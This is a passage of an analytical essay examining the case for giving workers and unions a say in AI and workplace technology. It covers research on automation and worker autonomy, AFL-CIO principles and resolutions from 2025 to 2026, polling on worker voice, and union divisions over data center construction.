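The study supports this claim less than it seems to. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined industry figures on robots in 20 European countries with surveys of workers in 2010, 2015 and 2021. Nikolova and colleagues estimated that doubling robotization, their measure of how quickly an industry added robots, reduced workers' sense of autonomy by about 1% and their sense that their work was meaningful by 0.9%. People who worked with computers did not lose autonomy, and the researchers interpreted working with a computer as controlling the machine. But they did not know whether anyone in the surveys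 worked with a robot, so an accountant at a car factory could count as controlling one. They left the role of unions to future research.

Kochan, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a nationally representative survey to examine the "voice gap," the difference between how much say workers expect at work and how much they have. Newer figures support the essay's claim that most workers want more say over technology. In a survey of more than 18,000 workers, 55% had less influence over new technology than they thought they should have, according to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*. Among workers with this gap, 28% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46% of those whose influence matched what they thought it should be. Part of that difference may be because employers who listen to workers about software also treat them well in other ways.

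Workers' wish for more say isn't evidence of whether a system would work better if they had it. Gallup cites earlier research in which worker input improved an organization's performance, but the essay's own studies don't compare the performance of a system designed with workers to that of a version designed without them. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily in a hotel by having half the floors use a version designed with housekeepers for a month and recording cleaning times, injuries and guest complaints.

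### What a union adds

Workers can notice a design flaw without a union. Housekeepers at a Marriott in Philadelphia who were still trying to unionize told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) how tiring it was when their app sent them to a room farther away. The app's maker said that each hotel could adapt it. The housekeepers hoped a union would give them a way to raise the problem with managers.

Researchers and employers can also involve workers in other ways. In *Working With Technology*, Kelmenson, Lowe and Schrock (2025) studied a publicly funded center in Oregon that brought factory workers into decisions about new technology at a medium-sized manufacturer. They credit the center with aligning workers' participation with managers' goals, and don't mention a union in their summary of the case.

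But a worker who identifies a flaw may also need protection when she speaks up and a way to get the flaw fixed. Even unionized housekeepers, for example, thought the rejected "decline" button would be too risky to use. At the West Coast hotel, though, the contract gave a housekeeper the right to ignore the app's order.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) counted how many of six kinds of contract provisions on these systems union members had. For each additional provision, members' agreement that they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. This holds after adjusting for demographics, sector and union. It doesn't show that the provisions give workers input, since strong unions may win both.

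Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found in *The Worker Voice Gap* that unionized workers report a larger gap than nonunion workers between the say they want over new technology and the say they have. Some of the difference arises because unionized workers want more input, possibly because a union has taught them to expect it, so the larger gap does not necessarily reflect badly on unions.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, is more skeptical and writes that traditional unions "cannot help much" with AI. It cites their low membership and argues that the effects of workplace technology are very hard to predict. That unpredictability is a particular problem for the essay. Many of the housekeepers' complaints in Spektor's studies depended on having used an app on the job, and problems with a technology that is still a research proposal are much harder to identify.

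### Conditions on public money

The essay's first proposal is that the government should require researchers who receive public money for new technology to work with labor. This would build on the CHIPS and Science Act and on a $504 million program of regional technology hubs, which must involve "labor or workforce training organizations." A hub could presumably meet that requirement by including a training provider but no union.

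The second proposal is to pay for the partnerships. Grants could cover the staff and administration that universities and unions need to work together, and agencies could reward companies that collaborate with labor. The third is better data, including regular updates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to its 2022 report on occupations at risk from AI and automation. Companies don't have to publish their workers' job classifications, so policymakers can't easily see which jobs a technology is changing. The last proposal is for Congress to expand bargaining rights.

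The data proposal is the easiest to defend, because it would be useful even to someone who disagreed with the rest. The labor requirement would suit some research projects much better than others. A team designing a hospital scheduling system can ask a nurses' union for help, but a team looking for a cheaper way to train language models has no obvious union to ask, since its work could be used in almost any job. That team might just collect a letter of support from whichever union agreed to write one.

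Like the CHIPS Act's incentives, grant conditions don't cover software that companies pay for themselves. According to the essay, the federal government spent $1.75 billion on nondefense AI research in 2022, a small amount compared with what technology companies spend. If the essay's first proposal had been law, it would have covered the study of the housekeepers' app, which already had a union partner, but not necessarily the app itself.

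Issues in Science and Technology published two responses in its next issue, both friendly. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, had created the institute that Ballantyne ran, and unsurprisingly wrote that the federation "certainly agrees." She added that involving workers would make the country more competitive, but gave no evidence.

Shalin Jyotishi of New America supported the idea but doubted that researchers were ready for it. Jyotishi wrote that universities, companies and national laboratories lack the skills, incentives and resources to work with the public, and that the proposed partnerships were "difficult to see implemented" without money to change that. Jyotishi suggested starting with pilot programs. New America was already working with the National Science Foundation on a similar program for community colleges, so it had experience with the problem and some stake in this solution.

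The following July, Jyotishi (2025) argued in *Why AI Researchers Need To Hear More From Workers and Unions* that unions also had to learn more about how technology is developed. Since most workers don't belong to a union, researchers would need other ways to reach them. Jyotishi suggested public deliberation forums and participatory technology assessments, in which ordinary people help to judge a technology. These would reach more workers than a union partnership, but participants would have no contract to enforce their recommendations.

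The essay's proposals had one early success in September 2024, when the National Science Foundation signed a memorandum of understanding with the AFL-CIO and the Tech Institute, agreeing to engage with workers and unions on emerging technologies. According to the essay, the memorandum sets up ways to share information about the foundation's funding priorities and to coordinate programs, outreach and education. That could help a union learn about a research program early enough to influence it, but the memorandum falls well short of making labor partners a condition of grants.

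The memorandum was to last five years, but the administration that signed it left office after four months. In July 2025 Jyotishi still recommended it as a model for other agencies, but named no research project that had come out of it. Jyotishi also noted that President Trump was seeking steep cuts to research funding and worker protections. It is unclear whether the foundation has acted on the memorandum since then.

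## The argument after Ballantyne left the AFL-CIO, 2025–2026

Ballantyne left the AFL-CIO in 2025, but the federation continued to make her main claims. By October, Edward Wytkind, who had co-written the 2022 essay with her, was the Tech Institute's interim executive director. In February 2026 the federation named Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board, to the post, as Smith (2026) reported in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*.

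Ballantyne is now Senior Fellow for Workers and Technology at New America. She had that title by July 2026, when she was listed in the program for NYU Stern's conference *AI and the Workforce* (2026). Some of her biographies are out of date. The one at Data & Society, a research institute she advises, gives her New America title at the top but still describes her as running the Tech Institute, and the one at the Albert Shanker Institute gives only the old post.

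### A panel in Washington

At the conference, on July 10, Ballantyne discussed economic policy with Maureen Conway of the Aspen Institute, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI and Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute. She called the moment a bit of a "Wild West" and compared it to being at the top of a rollercoaster without knowing whether the ride will be good or the rails will come off, according to NYU Stern's *Recap of the 2026 AI and the Workforce Conference* (2026).

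Research from earlier that day partly supported this uncertainty. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab saw no clear evidence yet of large-scale job disruption. Bharat Chandar of Stanford agreed that job losses across the economy were limited, but said employment seemed to be growing more slowly for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Sam Manning of GovAI, a research group, estimated that millions of workers, particularly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt if they lose their jobs.

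The other panelists mostly talked about how to produce and share AI's gains. Strain thought change might come more slowly than people expect and wanted more attention to productivity. Conway favored spreading capital ownership more widely, so that more people benefit from the start and the government has less to redistribute later. Dwyer said a public AI wealth fund could work well alongside a stronger safety net and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

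In her 2022 essay, Ballantyne also asked who shares in the gains, but she asked who makes the decisions as well. A wealth fund doesn't help much with the second question. It could send a housekeeper a check every year while the hotel still used an app to decide which room she cleaned next. Collective bargaining can cover both her pay and the app. But the fund could pay every housekeeper in the country, including the majority who have no union.

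### The principles of October 2025

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on October 15, 2025, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. It consists of eight principles and a program of education and campaigning. The AFL-CIO said it developed the initiative with input from workers and unions across industries and public services. It published the principles in its own name and did not credit Ballantyne.

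The AFL-CIO's principles are close to what Ballantyne and her co-authors had asked for. The federation wants worker input in research, during development and deployment, and at the bargaining table, much like the three seats in the 2022 essay. The principles also repeat the 2024 essay's case for involving workers in publicly funded research, but include no new evidence that involving them makes technology safer or more effective.

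They are more specific than the 2022 essay about what workers should be able to do once an employer has an AI system. Workers should know what data the system collects about them, and it should collect that data only if they opt in. A person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. Workers should also be able to use their professional judgment to override the system without retaliation. A union could write most of this into a contract. Hiring is harder to cover, since a union usually doesn't represent people still applying for a job.

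The principle on government purchasing is probably the most useful addition. The federation says public agencies should not adopt AI tools that affect work or services until they have negotiated with their workers and unions early in development. A city can require a human override in the software it buys, so public employees' unions could use these negotiations to influence a product's design.

The principles also say that unions have negotiated over new technology for more than a hundred years and that AI "is no different." But a later principle describes AI as often a "black box" that leaves workers in the dark, which is a reason to doubt this. Anyone can time an assembly line with a watch, but if a program gives a worker a low score that even her manager can't explain, the union may get every record the employer has and still not know what to contest. Contracts may therefore need clauses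 that older machinery did not require, such as a ban on discipline the employer cannot explain.

### A summit, a poll and a stronger demand

On March 26, 2026, the AFL-CIO and the Tech Institute brought workers, lawmakers and policy experts together for a Workers First AI Summit (National AFL-CIO News, 2026, *This Is How We Build A Future That Works*). Labor leaders there called on Congress and state legislatures to regulate AI, while the Trump administration wanted to deregulate the industry (Weykamp, 2026, *Punching In*). Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said the rules should stop practices such as surveillance in bathrooms and firing by app. Laws against these practices would also protect workers without a union.

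On May 13 the federation released polling it had done with David Binder Research, along with focus groups and surveys by Data for Progress, according to The Stand (2026), a labor news site. More than nine in ten respondents supported most of the protections they were asked about, including requirements for training and transparency.

The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 72% of voters wanted workers to have a voice in how AI is implemented on the job. This figure, which seems to come from the same research, measures support for Ballantyne's position more directly. Larger shares said workers must know if AI is monitoring them (85%), wanted meaningful human oversight (79%), and thought workers should share in the profits AI creates (78%). Worker voice was popular, but a little less so than protections that a government could provide without involving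 workers in any decision.

The 72% also doesn't show how much voice people had in mind. People could agree with the statement whether they wanted employers to send out a questionnaire before buying software or wanted the union to be able to block the purchase. In an AFL-CIO statement, Shuler went further than the poll results when she said that the vast majority of workers "agree on how to move forward on AI" and trust the labor movement to do it. A poll's sponsor has an interest in interpreting its results favorably, and unions were about to disagree publicly over one of the largest questions about AI.

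In June the AFL-CIO's convention passed *Resolution 7* (2026), which calls for a future in which working people are "in the driver's seat deciding how and whether" AI is developed and deployed. Ballantyne's essays had asked for less, an equal seat and consultation, whereas the power to decide whether a technology gets developed at all would amount to a veto.

The resolution calls only for public and private employers to bargain over the development and deployment of AI in the workplace. An employer that bargains can still say no, so this would leave workers with much less control than the driver's seat metaphor suggests.

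### Who gains from a data center

If workers are to decide whether AI is developed, it matters which workers do. In 2026 this question came up mainly over data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. Members of some unions build these centers, while members of others fear what AI will do to their jobs.

Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, a local electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of the work, and its members are getting many more hours. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March and a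 labor agreement for a data center campus in Michigan in April.

Construction unions have also helped the industry politically. Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth told Fortune (2026) that Democrats were reluctant to back her bill to regulate data centers because it competed with a union-backed bill that she considered weaker. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained to the city council that union members holding signs reading "vote yes for union jobs" had bullied people at a meeting.

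Other unions want construction to stop for now. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause it until federal safeguards are in place. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants support the bill. Arria also found that some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from their own members.

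Two union officials disagreed about data centers in newspapers. In August Don Slaiman, of the electricians' local in Northern Virginia, wrote that people who want to keep streaming movies, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied that labor should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Each position fits the interests of the union's members, since electricians get paid to build data centers, while the software that runs in them could later harm office workers.

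The AFL-CIO has tried to keep both groups. At the June convention, Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and co-chair of the federation's task force on AI in the states, called for action on AI but rejected the moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). She argued that companies could build data centers responsibly. Her position is consistent, since a state can allow a data center and still forbid employers to fire people by algorithm. But it will not satisfy workers who think they will lose their jobs if computing power grows, however well the law regulates it.

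The American Federation of Teachers also takes a middle position. It runs an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders presented the moratorium proposal, but has said the union does not support a moratorium. Public opposition to data centers did well on midterm ballots, but labor failed to turn it into a wider campaign on AI. Mills Rodrigo blames that failure on this kind of disunity.

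All of this weakens Ballantyne's argument more for decisions about AI as a whole, such as how much of it to build or which research to fund, than for decisions about how it is used in a particular job. An electrician who wants more data centers may also want a say over the software that tracks his truck, and the dispute doesn't stop his union from bargaining over it. But a developer or federal agency that asks what "workers" want on the broader questions will get different answers from different unions, and a company can choose to consult the union whose members it pays.

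### How far unions can settle it

The best reply is that unions exist to settle conflicts like this. Workers in the same company have always wanted different things. Older ones may care most about pensions and younger ones about pay, and the union has to agree on a single set of demands. Members elect its leaders and usually vote on the contract. A manager who consults employees one by one can pick the answers that suit the company, and the employees have no way to work out a compromise among themselves.

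AFSCME, which represents public employees, used a procedure like this for AI in August 2026, so members who disagreed had delegates to lobby. AFSCME reports that its convention considered all 87 submitted resolutions and approved one on data centers and another on AI in the workplace. The first, *Data Centers* (2026), cites the pressure that data centers put on water utilities and local governments, where many of the union's members work.

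A union vote can settle a conflict unfairly. Suppose one union represents 300 drivers and 100 office staff at a private bus company. The company offers a $2,000 raise to everyone who stays if the union accepts software that eliminates 40 office jobs. The drivers could approve this by 300 votes to 100 even if every office worker objected. The law requires the union to represent all of them fairly, but courts give unions a lot of room to compromise. A better deal might give the 360 who stay a $1,500 raise and use the remaining $180,000 a year to help the 40 who leave. That is $4,500 each, which could pay for some retraining but would not replace a salary. The office staff have a chance at this deal only because they share a union with the drivers.

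The electricians and office workers in the data center dispute mostly belong to different unions within the AFL-CIO. A union that dislikes one of the federation's resolutions can leave, as several large ones did in 2005. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) described the federation as heading toward a potential inflection point over the issue. The federation's resolution on AI condemns technology companies at length but takes no position on a data center moratorium.

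Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a way for the two sides to cooperate. Because so many people oppose data centers, AI companies need the support of the unions that build them, and those unions could demand job protections and a share of the profits in return. Striking for these demands would be risky, since federal law restricts strikes against one employer to put pressure on another, and electricians usually work for a contractor. But the unions could make their political support conditional, for example by sending members to a council meeting only if the company promises to stay neutral when its own office staff try to organize. However, construction unions would be risking their members' work to benefit other people, and they have already given much of their political support.

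Even if unions managed all this, most people with a stake in the outcome would have no vote. Few of the clerical workers Manning worries about belong to a union, so the labor movement could reach a compromise on AI through fair procedures and still give too much weight to electricians, who are there to argue for their jobs.
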